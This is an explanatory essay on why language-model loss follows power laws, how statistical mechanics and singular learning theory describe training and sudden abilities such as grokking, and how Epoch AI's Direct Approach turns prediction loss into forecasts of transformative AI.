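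### The dimension of the data

An earlier paper, *A Neural Scaling Law from the Dimension of the Data Manifold* (Sharma and Kaplan, 2020), derives the size exponent from geometry. It assumes that a network maps its inputs onto a surface with $d$ dimensions, uses its parameters to divide that surface into small cells, and approximates the right answer within each cell with a flat piece. Halving the width of the cells takes $2^d$ times as many parameters and cuts the error to a quarter, so the squared error falls to a sixteenth. The size exponent is therefore about $4/d$.

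This worked well when Sharma and Kaplan trained networks to imitate other networks with a known number of inputs, and fairly well for simple image classifiers. It failed for language. The exponent of 0.076 implies about 53 dimensions, but they measured at least 90 in a small GPT-2 model. They point out that $4/d$ is only a lower limit on the exponent, because data with a simple structure can be easier to learn, and the measurements are consistent with that limit. But they admit that an exact match would have been more exciting. Chinchilla's exponent for model size, which comes from a fit that allows for a floor on the loss, implies only about 11 dimensions, which makes the mismatch worse.

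### Power laws without power laws in the data

All of these theories except the geometric one trace the power law in the loss to a power law in the text. Barkeshli and colleagues show that the loss can follow a power law even when the data doesn't contain one. They generated a random network of about 8,000 points and 50,000 links, and trained small transformers to predict the next step of a random walk along its links. Neither the network nor the walk contains a power law, but the loss still fell as a power law, with a data exponent of 0.75.

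They then trained models on increasingly realistic text. They started with bigram text, in which each token depends only on the one before it, then used text generated by one-layer and two-layer transformers, and finally real web pages. The size exponent fell from 0.98 for bigrams to about 0.5 for the two-layer transformer's text, but the data exponent stayed close to 0.5 throughout.

In bigram text, tokens before the previous one don't help predict the next, so more training data can't help a model use more context. Yet the loss fell with data at about the same rate as on real text. Cagnetta and colleagues' theory allows for this, because learning within the usable context determines how fast the loss falls whenever it is slower than the growth of that context. But the result suggests that growing context is only one of several things that can produce a power law, and perhaps not the most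 important one in these experiments.

*Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (Liu, Liu and Gore, 2025) proposes a mechanism that depends on the model instead. A language model represents each token as a list of $m$ numbers, where $m$ is the model's width, usually a few thousand at most. It has to represent far more than $m$ words and concepts, so their representations overlap and interfere. When many representations share $m$ dimensions, the typical squared overlap between two of them is about $1/m$. The loss caused by interference should therefore halve when the width doubles, almost regardless of how common each concept is.

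The prediction held in a small model with adjustable overlap. With overlap suppressed, the model represented only the most common concepts, and its loss followed a power law only if the concepts' frequencies did. Across four families of real language models, the measured exponent for model width was 0.91 ± 0.04, a little below the predicted 1. The theory doesn't cover how loss depends on the amount of training data.

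### Are the exponents fixed?

In *Neural Scaling Universality*, Liu and Gore (2026) combine this mechanism with two others and conclude that the main exponents are the same for nearly all text. Their data exponent comes from the function that turns a model's scores into probabilities. As the model grows more confident, changing the scores affects the probabilities less, so the training signal fades. They argue that the excess loss therefore falls with an exponent of one third. They also derive an exponent of one third for parameters and one sixth for compute, if engineers choose the best model shape and size. Halving the excess loss would then take 8 times as much data or 64 times as much compute.

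| Theory | Resource | Predicted exponent | Measured exponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cagnetta and colleagues | Training text | 0.185 (TinyStories), 0.141 (WikiText) | 0.15 to 0.19, 0.13 to 0.17 (no floor) |
| Dębowski | Training text | 0.2 | 0.366 (Chinchilla) |
| Dębowski | Parameters | 0.25 | 0.348 (Chinchilla) |
| Sharma and Kaplan | Parameters | At most 0.044 if exact | 0.076 (no floor) |
| Liu and colleagues | Width | 1 | 0.91 |
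| Liu and Gore | Training text | 0.333 | 0.366 (Chinchilla) |
| Liu and Gore | Parameters | 0.333 | 0.348 (Chinchilla) |

Liu and Gore come closest to Chinchilla's exponents. But their evidence is weaker than it looks in the table, because they knew those exponents in advance and left out the runs with the least training data, which didn't follow the predicted curve. When they let the exponent vary for four Pythia models, they got values between 0.31 and 0.37 for the training-time exponent. They treat training time as equivalent to data.

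Liu and Gore suggest that Cagnetta and colleagues may be right about early training, when a model's predictions are still vague and the statistics of the text matter most. Later, as the predictions sharpen, the exponent would be one third. Researchers could settle this by training models on two kinds of text with different values of $\gamma/(2\beta)$, using much more data than Cagnetta and colleagues did, and fitting a floor in each case. If Liu and Gore are right, both data exponents should end up near one third. If the exponents instead differ by the predicted amount, the statistics of the text matter at scale too.

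The answer would affect forecasts of what happens when developers run short of new text. In Cagnetta and colleagues' theory, training on the same text again doesn't reveal fainter correlations, because the coincidences in it stay the same, so progress depends on finding more text. Liu and Gore think the number of training steps limits pretraining, so repeating a data set could keep lowering the loss if it is large and varied enough.

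## Temperature and phase transitions in training

Theories of scaling exponents concern how fast the loss falls as resources grow. Physicists have also studied training itself, using statistical mechanics, which derives the behaviour of matter from the random motion of its particles. A network's "energy" is its error on the training data, and its "temperature" is the amount of randomness in the updates to its weights. Neither involves heat. The approach gives exact answers for the simplest networks and some help with setting learning rates for large ones. People also use it to argue that AI abilities appear suddenly, as ice melts, which would matter a great deal for forecasting if anyone could calculate the point at which an ability appears.

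### How much a perceptron can store

A perceptron is one of the simplest neural networks. It multiplies each of $N$ input numbers by a weight, adds up the results, and outputs yes if the total is positive and no otherwise. Suppose a researcher gives it $P$ random input patterns and labels each one yes or no by tossing a coin. How large can $P$ get before no choice of weights reproduces every label?

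There are $2^P$ ways to label the patterns. In 1965 Thomas Cover, who later devised the betting game for measuring the entropy of English, counted how many of them a perceptron can learn. Each pattern splits the space of possible weights in two with a flat boundary, with yes on one side and no on the other. The $P$ boundaries together cut the space into regions, and each region corresponds to one learnable labelling. A new pattern adds one region for every existing region that its boundary passes through. The boundary is itself a space with one dimension fewer, cut up by the same $P$ patterns, so the number of regions $C$ follows

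$$C(P+1, N) = C(P, N) + C(P, N-1)$$

The share of labellings that the perceptron can learn is the probability of getting fewer than $N$ heads in $P-1$ fair coin tosses. This share is exactly one half when $P = 2N$. *Computational models of learning and synaptic plasticity* (2024) defines the perceptron's capacity at this point, as two patterns per weight.

As patterns are added, larger perceptrons lose the ability to learn arbitrary labels more abruptly. A perceptron with 10 weights can learn 69 per cent of the possible labellings of 18 patterns and 33 per cent of those of 22. With 1,000 weights, the share falls from over 99.999 per cent at 1,800 patterns to about 0.001 per cent at 2,200.

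The physicist Elizabeth Gardner reached the same number in 1988 by treating the weights much like particles in a material. She calculated the fraction of possible weight settings that label every pattern correctly. *On the capacity of neural networks* (2022) explains that with few patterns this fraction is large and two solutions picked at random have little in common. As patterns are added, the fraction shrinks and the solutions become more alike, until they coincide at capacity. *Another look at the Gardner problem* (Stojnic, 2013) reports that mathematicians later proved many of the findings she had obtained with less rigorous methods from physics.

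This is a parameter-free prediction, but it applies to random patterns. *Storage of correlated patterns in a perceptron* shows that capacity depends strongly on structure in the data. If every pattern has an exact duplicate with the same label, capacity doubles to four patterns per weight, and if the duplicate has the opposite label, capacity drops to zero. Capacity also measures only memorisation, but a useful model has to handle questions it hasn't seen.

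### The learning rate as a temperature

Large language models are far too complicated for Gardner's calculation. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Thermodynamic Laws for Large Language Model Training*, instead start from a simplified picture of the loss, in which a river runs along the floor of a steep valley. Training drifts slowly down the river while bouncing quickly between the valley walls. If $x$ is the distance from the valley floor and $y$ the distance along the river, the loss is

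$$\ell(x, y) = c(y) + \tfrac{1}{2}\, a(y)\, x^2$$

where $c(y)$ is the loss on the floor and $a(y)$ is the curvature of the walls. Stochastic gradient descent, the basic training algorithm, estimates the slope of the loss from a small random batch of text at each step, so the estimate contains noise of some typical size $\sigma_g$. The slope pulls $x$ back towards the floor and the noise knocks it away. Eventually the two balance, and the spread $\sigma$ of $x$ stops changing:

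$$\sigma^2 = (1 - \eta a)^2 \sigma^2 + \eta^2 \sigma_g^2 \quad\Rightarrow\quad \sigma^2 \approx \frac{\eta\, \sigma_g^2}{2a}$$

Here $\eta$ is the learning rate, and the approximation holds when $\eta a$ is small. The average extra loss from bouncing is $\tfrac{1}{2} a \sigma^2$, or about $\eta \sigma_g^2 / 4$, which does not depend on the curvature $a$. This is the same result as equipartition in physics, where a stiff spring and a slack one at the same temperature hold the same average energy.

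| Physics | Counterpart in training |
|---|---|
| Temperature | Learning rate |
| Heat | Extra loss from bouncing between the walls |
| Heat capacity | Extra loss per unit of learning rate |
| Entropy | Logarithm of the width of the valley |

Liu and colleagues tested this on GPT-2 small (124 million parameters). They trained it at a learning rate of 0.0006, then lowered the rate to various final values over the last 1,000 of 10,000 steps. Except at low final rates, the loss followed a straight line, 3.145 plus 110 times the final rate. The second term is the "heat", which at the full learning rate is about 0.066 nats, or 2 per cent of the loss. The theory predicts a straight line, but its intercept and slope come from the fit. Liu and colleagues use the slope to estimate that the valley has five million steep directions, about 4 per cent of the number of parameters. Nobody has counted those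 directions in another way, so the estimate doesn't test the theory.

They also derived the best way to cool the model. At each step they chose the learning rate that would reduce the spread most, and found

$$\eta_t = \frac{\eta/2}{1 + t/t_h}, \qquad t_h = \frac{2}{a\eta}$$

The learning rate should halve at once and then decline roughly in inverse proportion to time. It halves at first because the spread stays the same if the rate is left unchanged or set to zero, and the best value lies midway. The formula worked on an artificial loss with 10,000 equally steep directions, but that test mostly checks the algebra, since the loss satisfies the assumptions exactly. Liu and colleagues didn't try this schedule on a language model, but they point out that it resembles schedules other researchers had already found to work well.

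Another of their results, more useful in practice, is that the time needed to cool to a given final learning rate has an upper limit that doesn't depend on the starting rate. This suggests that engineers can train at a higher rate without taking much longer to cool. In GPT-2, higher rates gave a lower final loss until training broke down numerically at 0.0015.

The theory also includes an entropic force, which pushes training towards wider parts of the valley and could stop it from moving down the river. If the force were strong, runs with different step sizes would end at clearly different losses, even if their learning rates added up to the same total. Such runs with GPT-2 ended at nearly the same loss, so the force was weak, at least early in training.

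### Where equilibrium fails

These results assume thermal equilibrium, in which the pull of the loss slope and the noise have had time to balance. In GPT-2, this assumption failed when the learning rate fell too fast. The straight line implies that the lowest final rate is best, but the loss was lowest at a final rate of about 0.00005 and rose again below that. The learning rate sets how far each step moves the weights, so it controls the speed of training as well as the temperature. Lowering it therefore also slows training, which can leave fluctuations in the weights that haven't had time to die away.

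The flat directions are a bigger problem because they settle so slowly. With plain stochastic gradient descent, a direction with curvature $a$ takes about $1/(a\eta)$ steps to settle. At a learning rate of 0.0006, a direction with a curvature of 0.01 would need about 170,000 steps, but the GPT-2 runs lasted only 10,000. A perfectly flat direction never settles. If only 4 per cent of directions are steep, most of the network is never near equilibrium, and what it learns presumably depends mainly on its slow movement along the flat directions.

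Gradient noise is also stronger in some directions than others and changes as the model learns, because it comes from differences between batches of text. A material in equilibrium, by contrast, has the same temperature in every direction. A formula that treats the trained network as a random draw from an equilibrium distribution is therefore an approximation, and there is no physical guarantee that it is accurate.

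### Free energy and stages of learning

Singular learning theory, developed by the mathematician Sumio Watanabe, avoids the dynamics by studying an ideal Bayesian learner instead. This learner considers every possible setting of the weights and makes each one more or less probable according to how well it fits $n$ examples. The free energy of a region of weight space is minus the logarithm of the total weight that the learner gives to that region, so the region with the lowest free energy dominates. (Variational free energy is an upper bound on the same kind of quantity.) For large $n$, Watanabe proved that

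$$F_n \approx n L_n + \lambda \log n$$

where $L_n$ is the loss per example at the best point in the region. The number $\lambda$, the local learning coefficient, measures how quickly good solutions become rare as one demands a lower loss. If the learner accepts only settings within $\varepsilon$ of the best loss, their volume shrinks roughly as $\varepsilon^{\lambda}$. With a single weight $w$ and a loss of $w^2$, the acceptable range has a width proportional to $\varepsilon^{1/2}$, so $\lambda$ is 1/2. With a loss of $w^4$, which is much flatter near its minimum, $\lambda$ is 1/4. A weight that doesn't affect the loss adds nothing, so $\lambda$ measures complexity better than a count of parameters does. The formula follows because $n$ examples can distinguish losses only down to about $1/n$. The acceptable volume is then about $n^{-\lambda}$, and minus its logarithm is $\lambda \log n$.

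The formula implies that learning can switch abruptly from a simple solution to a complex one. Suppose a simple solution has a loss of 0.51 and a $\lambda$ of 10, while a complex one has a loss of 0.50 and a $\lambda$ of 50. With few examples, the learner favours the simple solution because its $\lambda$ is lower. The two free energies are equal at about 43,000 examples. At 40,000 the learner favours the simple solution by more than ten billion to one, and at 45,000 it favours the complex one by more than a billion to one. However, calculating this switching point requires the loss and $\lambda$ of both solutions, which a forecaster doesn't have for an ability that no model has learned yet.

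In *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*, Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024) looked for such stages in a real network by estimating $\lambda$ throughout the training of a 3-million-parameter language model. They divided training into five stages at the points where $\lambda$ levelled off, then looked for changes in the model during each stage. In the first stage the model learned which tokens tend to follow which, and in the second it learned common longer phrases. In the third and fourth it built the parts of an "induction" circuit, which continues a sequence that appeared earlier in the text. They found no significant change in the fifth.

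That is an impressive match for a measurement that uses no knowledge of language. But Hoogland and colleagues interpreted the stages after training, and they say that future work still has to establish a causal link. $\lambda$ also fell during the third stage, although the switches described by the theory normally raise it. Hoogland and colleagues call a full account of such falls an open problem. Nobody has established in general how the ideal learner relates to gradient descent. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026) extends the theory to reinforcement learning and predicts that agents will move from simple, poor strategies to complex, good ones, but not when they will do so.

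### What counts as a phase transition

Physicists define a phase transition as a point where a system's free energy per particle, as a function of a control setting such as temperature, stops being smooth in the limit of infinite size. In a first-order transition, such as boiling, a large-scale property called the order parameter jumps, and two phases can coexist. In a continuous transition, such as a magnet losing its magnetism as it warms, the order parameter changes without a jump, but its fluctuations grow without limit. Finite systems have only smooth curves, so a steep curve alone doesn't establish a phase transition. Physicists compare systems of different sizes and check whether the change keeps getting sharper as size increases. If it stops sharpening, it is a crossover rather than a phase transition.

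The perceptron passes this test. Its control setting is the number of patterns per weight, and the drop at two becomes vertical as the number of weights grows toward infinity. Claims about language models usually can't be tested this way because they plot an ability against model size. Size is then the control setting, so there is no separate size to take to infinity.

### Sudden abilities and the choice of metric

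*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) popularised the idea that language models acquire abilities in jumps. The paper calls an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. It describes this change as a phase transition, using the term loosely for a dramatic change that nobody would have foreseen from smaller systems.

| Ability | Model | Parameters | Training operations |
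|---|---|---|---|
| Adding and subtracting three-digit numbers | GPT-3 | 13 billion | 2.3 × 10²² |
| Adding and subtracting four- and five-digit numbers | GPT-3 | 175 billion | 3.1 × 10²³ |
| Beating chance on the MMLU exam | GPT-3 | 175 billion | 3.1 × 10²³ |
| Telling whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences | PaLM | 540 billion | 2.5 × 10²⁴ |

The last ability had already surprised some experts. GPT-3 failed the test even at its largest size, and its developers suggested that the model's design or training objective might be the cause. Google's PaLM, a larger model with a similar design, later passed.

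These thresholds vary with the model and how it is trained. LaMDA, another Google model, needed 68 billion parameters for the kind of arithmetic that GPT-3 could do with 13 billion. When researchers fine-tuned models to write out their intermediate steps, the technique began to help with eight-digit addition at 9 × 10¹⁹ operations, about 3,500 times less compute than GPT-3 needed for four- and five-digit sums without it.

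Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argue that many of the jumps came from the way researchers scored the answers. If only perfect five-digit answers count, a model that gets each digit right a quarter of the time would solve about one sum in a thousand, so it would probably score zero on a test of 100 sums. When they scored GPT-3's arithmetic by the number of wrong digits, its accuracy improved smoothly with model size. When they used far more test questions, even the small models beat chance. On BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests, over 92 per cent of the claimed jumps appeared under two metrics, one that requires an exact match and one that counts only the model's top choice in a multiple-choice question.

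Wei and colleagues had already reported that loss on six of the tasks improved even while accuracy stayed near chance, but they said this neither explained the jumps nor predicted where they would occur. The metric argument is convincing for arithmetic but weaker for multiple-choice questions, because a smoother metric can improve without the model getting better at answering them. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) makes this point about the Brier score, which adds up the squared errors in a model's probabilities. With four options, a model that always puts all its probability on A scores 1.5 on average, while one that gives every option 25 per cent halves that error to 0.75, even though neither model's answers depend on the question.

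*Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024) found another reason why smooth metrics don't make forecasts reliable. On a science exam, the log-probability of the correct answer rose reliably with compute for about 90 per cent of questions. The relationship was that strong for only about 40 per cent of questions after the correct answer's probability was compared with those of the wrong options. A model can double the probability of the right answer and still get the question wrong if the probability of a tempting alternative triples. Forecasting the score therefore requires forecasting the probabilities of the wrong options too, and using the Brier score didn't help.

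Some jumps remain when the metric changes. Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, still saw them on MMLU and a test of common sense when they used continuous probabilities. The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) lists others, including jumps on modular arithmetic and some translation tasks. Chance also affects whether a jump appears. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) trained small models of the same size to add numbers, starting each from a different random initialization, and they split into a group that could handle longer numbers and a group that couldn't. A laboratory that trained only one model at each size could therefore see either a jump or a steady climb. As of October 2026, the textbook-style account in *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still describes the suddenness of these abilities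 as contested.

### Grokking

The best evidence for a real transition comes from grokking, in which a network memorises its training examples quickly but answers new ones correctly only after much more training. The standard example is clock arithmetic, where numbers wrap around after $p$, so that 9 + 5 = 2 on a 12-hour clock. Researchers train a network on part of the addition table and test it on the rest.

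Bi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) applied the physicists' test in *Grokking as a Falsifiable Finite-Size Transition*. They kept the network the same, treated $p$ as the size of the system, and varied the share of the table used for training. Their order parameter measures how far the network's internal activity concentrates in a few directions. They trained 50 networks for each combination of size and share. As $p$ grew, the change became steeper. They also tracked a statistic that should be the same for every size at a true transition, and its curves for different sizes crossed at a common point, when training used about 39 per cent of the table. The variation between networks kept growing with $p$, whereas in a crossover it would level off.

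A closer look with $p$ up to 397 strengthened the case against a crossover but moved the crossing point to about 42 per cent. One statistic suggested a first-order jump, but the networks didn't split into two groups, as coexisting phases should, and Bi and colleagues leave the type of transition open. They measured the crossing point rather than deriving it beforehand. The result also doesn't imply that larger models acquire abilities in jumps, because the size in their test is that of the task, not the model.

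Other physical accounts of grokking disagree with one another. *Grokking as Dimensional Phase Transition in Neural Networks* (2026) tracks a scaling exponent for bursts of change in the gradients and reports that it rises from below 1 to above 1 when the network starts to generalise. *Dimensional Criticality at Grokking Across MLPs and Transformers* (2026), from the same month, reports that such an exponent falls from 1.12 to 0.92. Differences between the experiments may explain the opposite directions, but until someone works out which direction to expect, crossing 1 can't count as a successful prediction.

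*Noise-Driven Escape from Metastable Phases explains Grokking in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) makes a riskier prediction. It treats the memorising network as trapped behind a barrier that it crosses only when the noise is, by chance, strong enough. The logarithm of the waiting time should then be proportional to the batch size divided by the learning rate. Doubling the batch size would square the waiting time, turning 1,000 steps into a million. The derivation uses simplified linear networks, but anyone who runs grokking experiments could test the prediction in an ordinary network.

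### Predicting a jump in advance

Researchers have had most success with induction heads, the components that complete the induction circuit. If a text contains "Ada Lovelace" and later "Ada", an induction head raises the probability of "Lovelace". Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, fitted a formula for the number of training steps before these heads form:

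$$U = \frac{e^{13.26}}{B^{0.37}\, C^{0.62}}$$

$B$ is the number of text passages in each batch and $C$ is the length of each passage in tokens. Predicted and observed times correlated at 0.986, and model size had no significant effect across the range from 50 million to 7 billion parameters. This jump therefore depends on how much text the model sees at each step, not on the model reaching a critical size.

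In *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, Howe (2026) forecast when induction heads would form in small models. Induction heads rely on an earlier component that attends to the previous token, so that component's appearance can serve as a warning. In 30 models that differed only in their random starting points, induction followed the warning by a median of 975 steps, about 15 per cent of training. Howe fixed a forecasting rule based on this delay before running new models to test it. The forecast interval contained the actual time in all ten runs with a wider network and in nine of ten with a different artificial language.

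Howe then tried to break the rule. Halving the learning rate or the batch size more than doubled the gap, so Howe replaced the fixed gap with a ratio, in which induction appears about 1.19 times as far into training as the warning. That version passed a blind test of five runs. In a language designed to make looking back one token useful in itself, the warning also appeared in all ten models that couldn't learn induction. Combining the warning with early signs in the model's behaviour removed these false alarms.

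These forecasts work because researchers understand the circuit, and thermodynamics contributes little to them. Howe says that the forecasts have not been shown to work for frontier models, the most capable models of their time. Most abilities of concern have no known precursor, and a laboratory usually trains a frontier model only once, so it has no similar runs to learn the timing from.

Snell and colleagues predict the jump without any knowledge of circuits. Fine-tuning a model on a task makes the jump appear in weaker models, and more fine-tuning data makes it appear in weaker models still. They measured this shift in small models and extrapolated back to almost no fine-tuning data to predict the pretraining loss at which a model without fine-tuning should begin to beat chance. The predictions were within 0.1 nats on four benchmarks, and in some cases they needed only models trained on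 a quarter of the compute required for the jump. But for a model with 3 billion parameters trained on a trillion tokens, the corrected Chinchilla formula equates an error of 0.1 nats with at least a factor of four in compute, which is as large as the gap between those models and the jump. Larger models had also made the jump on all four benchmarks already, so Snell and colleagues could check their predictions but weren't forecasting an unknown result.

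Nobody appears to have published a correct prediction, made before training, of where a jump would occur in a frontier model. Developers can forecast a frontier model's loss, and Snell and colleagues note that forecasts of task performance can be very accurate once models have begun to improve on the task. Forecasting is harder for an ability that every existing model lacks, and nobody has yet used the temperature of training or the free energy formula to make a numerical prediction about such an ability.

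## Forecasting human-level AI from prediction loss

*Scaling transformative autoregressive models* (Barnett and Besiroglu, 2023), from Epoch AI, sets out the "Direct Approach", the most complete attempt to use information theory to forecast when human-level AI will arrive. Its central assumption is that if an expert can't tell a model's scientific papers from those of human scientists, the model must be at least as good at science as those scientists. A model's loss determines how much text an expert would need to tell the difference, and a scaling law gives the compute needed to reach a given loss.

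### How much text a judge needs

Suppose a judge reads a text one token at a time, without knowing whether a person or a model wrote it, and starts with even odds. If people would use the next token 2 per cent of the time and the model 1 per cent, the odds that a person wrote the text double. When a person did write it, the logarithm of the odds rises on average by $\sum p \ln (p/q)$ per token, where $p$ is the probability of a token in human writing and $q$ is its probability under the model. This average is the KL divergence, which equals the model's loss $L$ minus the entropy rate $H$ of human text.

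If the judge stops on reaching confidence $\gamma$, the average number of tokens needed is

$$K \approx \frac{(2\gamma - 1)\,\ln\frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}}{L - H}$$

At 90 per cent confidence, the judge stops when the odds reach nine to one either way, a natural log-odds of 2.20 in size. The judge is right nine times in ten, so the log-odds move towards the right answer by an average of 0.9 × 2.20 − 0.1 × 2.20, or 1.76. If the model's loss is 0.01 nats per token above the entropy of human text, the judge needs about 1.76 / 0.01, or 176, tokens.

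This is an ideal judge, who knows both sets of probabilities exactly. Barnett and Besiroglu assume that a human expert learns less from each token by a constant "slowdown" factor. With a slowdown of 50, the expert would need about 8,800 tokens from the same model to be 90 per cent sure. Epoch AI puts the average scientific paper at about 5,600 tokens, so the model could usually write a whole paper before the expert was that sure.

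### From a loss to a date

The Chinchilla formula gives the compute needed to reach a given loss. If developers divide compute optimally between model size and data, the excess loss is proportional to compute raised to the power $-\alpha\beta/(\alpha+\beta)$, which is −0.155 with the original constants and −0.178 with the corrected ones. Reducing the excess loss to 0.01 nats takes about 3 × 10³² operations with the original constants and 3 × 10³⁰ with the corrected ones. Even the lower figure is more than 3,000 times what Grok 4's training chips could have performed at full speed. Doubling the length of text that a model can sustain takes 88 times as much compute with the original constants, or 49 times with the corrected ones.

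Predicting a date also requires forecasting how much compute developers will have. Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox* cites estimates that training compute has grown fourfold a year, while better algorithms have cut the compute needed for a given result to a third each year. Together these trends multiply effective compute by 12 a year. OpenAI trained GPT-4, released in March 2023, with about 2 × 10²⁵ operations. If effective compute grew twelvefold a year from there, it would reach 3 × 10³⁰ operations around the start of 2028 and 3 × 10³² in late 2029.

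Epoch AI's own forecast used probability distributions instead of single numbers. It was a forecast of transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did.

| Input | Default range in 2023 | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Human slowdown | 10 to 290 (15th to 85th percentile), median 53 | Poll of staff |
| Tokens the model must sustain | 2,000 to 222,000 | Poll of staff, guided by the length of a paper |
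| Yearly gain from better algorithms | 1.6-fold to 4.5-fold | Past progress in computer vision |
| Yearly growth in spending on the largest training runs | 34 to 91 per cent | Past spending |
| Cost of the largest training run in 2023 | $60 million | Estimated cost of GPT-4 |

With these defaults, the median date for transformative AI was 2036, with a 70 per cent chance by 2050. Rose Hadshar and the Forecasting Research Institute then replaced the inputs for spending and algorithms with predictions from a 2022 forecasting tournament. The median moved to 2052 with experts' predictions and to 2065 with those of superforecasters, people with excellent records of forecasting geopolitical events. Spending growth mattered most. The superforecasters had expected spending to grow by 6 to 11 per cent a year, which could hardly have paid for training runs whose power use has roughly doubled annually.

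Epoch AI later raised its range for spending growth to between 146 and 246 per cent a year, and the latest version of its model gives a median of 2029. The median moved by 36 years across these forecasts even though they all used the same information theory, which is the part that distinguishes the model from other forecasts.

In a post introducing the method, *A proposed method for forecasting transformative AI*, Barnett wrote that it might be useless for forecasting transformative AI and called this "the most likely outcome". Barnett still hoped that it would be better than existing methods, such as estimates based on the brain's computing power, and that experiments could narrow its uncertainties.

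### How good are human judges?

The slowdown factor is the obvious thing to measure in such an experiment. Barnett and Besiroglu proposed showing volunteers a text one word at a time and paying them to decide quickly and accurately whether a person or a model wrote it. Researchers would compare the number of words the volunteers needed with the number an ideal judge would need. Liu points out that nobody knows the true probabilities of human text, so nobody can calculate exactly what an ideal judge would do. Liu suggests using text from two language models instead, since their probabilities are known.

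Liu also made an estimate from *Human or Not?*, an online game in which people chatted for two minutes and then guessed whether their partner was a person or a bot. Players guessed correctly 60 to 70 per cent of the time after reading roughly 30 to 50 tokens, which corresponds to 0.01 to 0.03 nats of evidence per token. If the bots had GPT-4's excess loss, which Liu calculates as 0.14 nats, the slowdown is between 5 and 14. With the corrected constants, the loss is 0.083 nats and the slowdown is about 3 to 8. But the players could ask questions, and the bots included several models that companies had trained to chat, so the estimate is only a first guess.

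That guess is well below Epoch AI's median of 53, and a lower slowdown means a later date. Convergence Analysis' *Now THIS is forecasting* (2024) varied the inputs to a version of the model whose median was 2033. A slowdown between 5 and 100 moved the median to 2039, and one between 2 and 5 moved it to 2076. Requiring the AI to sustain ten times as much text moved the median to 2057.

The forecast date depends, oddly, on how observant people are. If judges learned to spot AI writing more quickly, the date would move decades later, although no AI system would have become worse at science. The slowdown could be defended as a way to filter out differences that don't matter, since an ideal judge would notice that a model uses semicolons slightly too often, while an expert might notice only faulty reasoning. But then the important quantity is the share of the excess loss that comes from faulty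 reasoning, which can't be determined from the total loss. Two models could both have an excess of 0.01 nats, one entirely from quirks of style and the other from a serious mistake in every proof.

### Whose entropy is the floor?

The calculation treats the irreducible loss in the Chinchilla formula as the entropy of human text. A commenter on Barnett's post objected that this constant is only the limit for one kind of model, trained in one way on one dataset. Barnett replied that the constant should equal the entropy if the family of models is flexible enough, but conceded that it probably doesn't in practice, because a model sees only a limited amount of earlier text.

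This concession matters much more here than it does for ordinary loss forecasts. If the true entropy is 0.05 nats below the fitted floor, even an infinitely large model of this kind keeps an excess loss of 0.05 nats. An ideal judge would detect the model after about 35 tokens, and a human judge with a slowdown of 50 after about 1,760, so the model could never get through a whole paper undetected. An error of 0.05 nats in the floor therefore changes the forecast from 3 × 10³⁰ operations to never. The original and corrected values for the floor differ by 0.12 nats, more than twice that error.

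Convergence Analysis replaced the original constants with the corrected ones in Epoch AI's notebook, whose assumptions differ somewhat from the interactive model's. The median date moved from 2054 to 2044, and the median compute requirement fell from 10³⁶ to 10³⁴ operations.

Liu's version of the forecast is even more sensitive to the constants. Assuming a slowdown of 10, Liu calculated that a scaled-up GPT able to sustain a 4,000-word paper would need about two billion times GPT-4's compute and cost 200 years of world GDP. He concluded that the first human-level AI would need something besides scale, such as better data or a better architecture. When I repeat the calculation with the corrected constants, the requirement falls to about nine million times GPT-4's compute, which would cost less than one year of world GDP.

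### Competence without imitation

Barnett and Besiroglu stress that a model can be competent without being indistinguishable from a person. A program that plays Go far better than any human is easy to tell apart from a human player. The Direct Approach therefore gives only an upper limit on the compute needed, assuming that the scaling law holds. Epoch AI tried to correct for this by using judgement, rather than the theory, to move every requirement closer to 10²⁵ operations, so that a requirement of 10³², for example, became 10³⁰.

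Turing tests show how far a model's success at imitating people can diverge from its ability. In UC San Diego's *AI can seem more human than real humans*, people took LLaMa-3.1-405B for the human 56 per cent of the time, which was not statistically distinguishable from chance. They picked GPT-4o only 21 per cent of the time, slightly less often than ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s. GPT-4o is far more capable than ELIZA, so a lack of ability can't explain its low score.

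*Language Models Are Better Than Humans at Next-token Prediction* (2022) found that people are worse than models at predicting web text, so a commenter asked why any particular loss should indicate human-level reasoning. Barnett answered that the method uses only people's ability to tell finished texts apart, not their ability to predict tokens. That seems right, because a scientist can write an excellent paper without being able to guess the next word of somebody else's.

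Using papers as the test is harder to defend. One commenter noted that the equations describing nature are often short, but finding them takes far more thought than their length suggests. Another argued that science requires observing the world, and that existing text doesn't contain the results of experiments nobody has done. Barnett agreed, and said the real target is a model that can reason reliably over long stretches of text.

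### Models that learn from success

Developers now supplement pretraining with reinforcement learning, more computation when answering, and access to tools. The Chinchilla formula has no term for any of these.

Reinforcement learning can even make a model more capable while making it worse by the Direct Approach's measure. Suppose it teaches a model to solve many more problems, but also gives it a distinctive style that adds 0.1 nats per token to its divergence from human text. An ideal judge could then identify the model after about 18 tokens, so its score on the measure would fall.

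A defender could keep the upper limit valid by counting reinforcement learning as algorithmic progress, since it achieves a given level of ability with less compute. But forecasters would then have to measure the gain on tasks instead of in loss, and Epoch AI's default rate of algorithmic progress came from image classifiers.

The Direct Approach treats text as a process whose statistics never change, but what people write depends on events outside the text. One commenter on Barnett's post made a better forecast than the Direct Approach did. The commenter expected progress to be fastest where developers could cheaply let models act and learn from the consequences, likely in areas such as code and mathematics. Those are two of the areas where AI has since advanced most.

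### From loss to tasks

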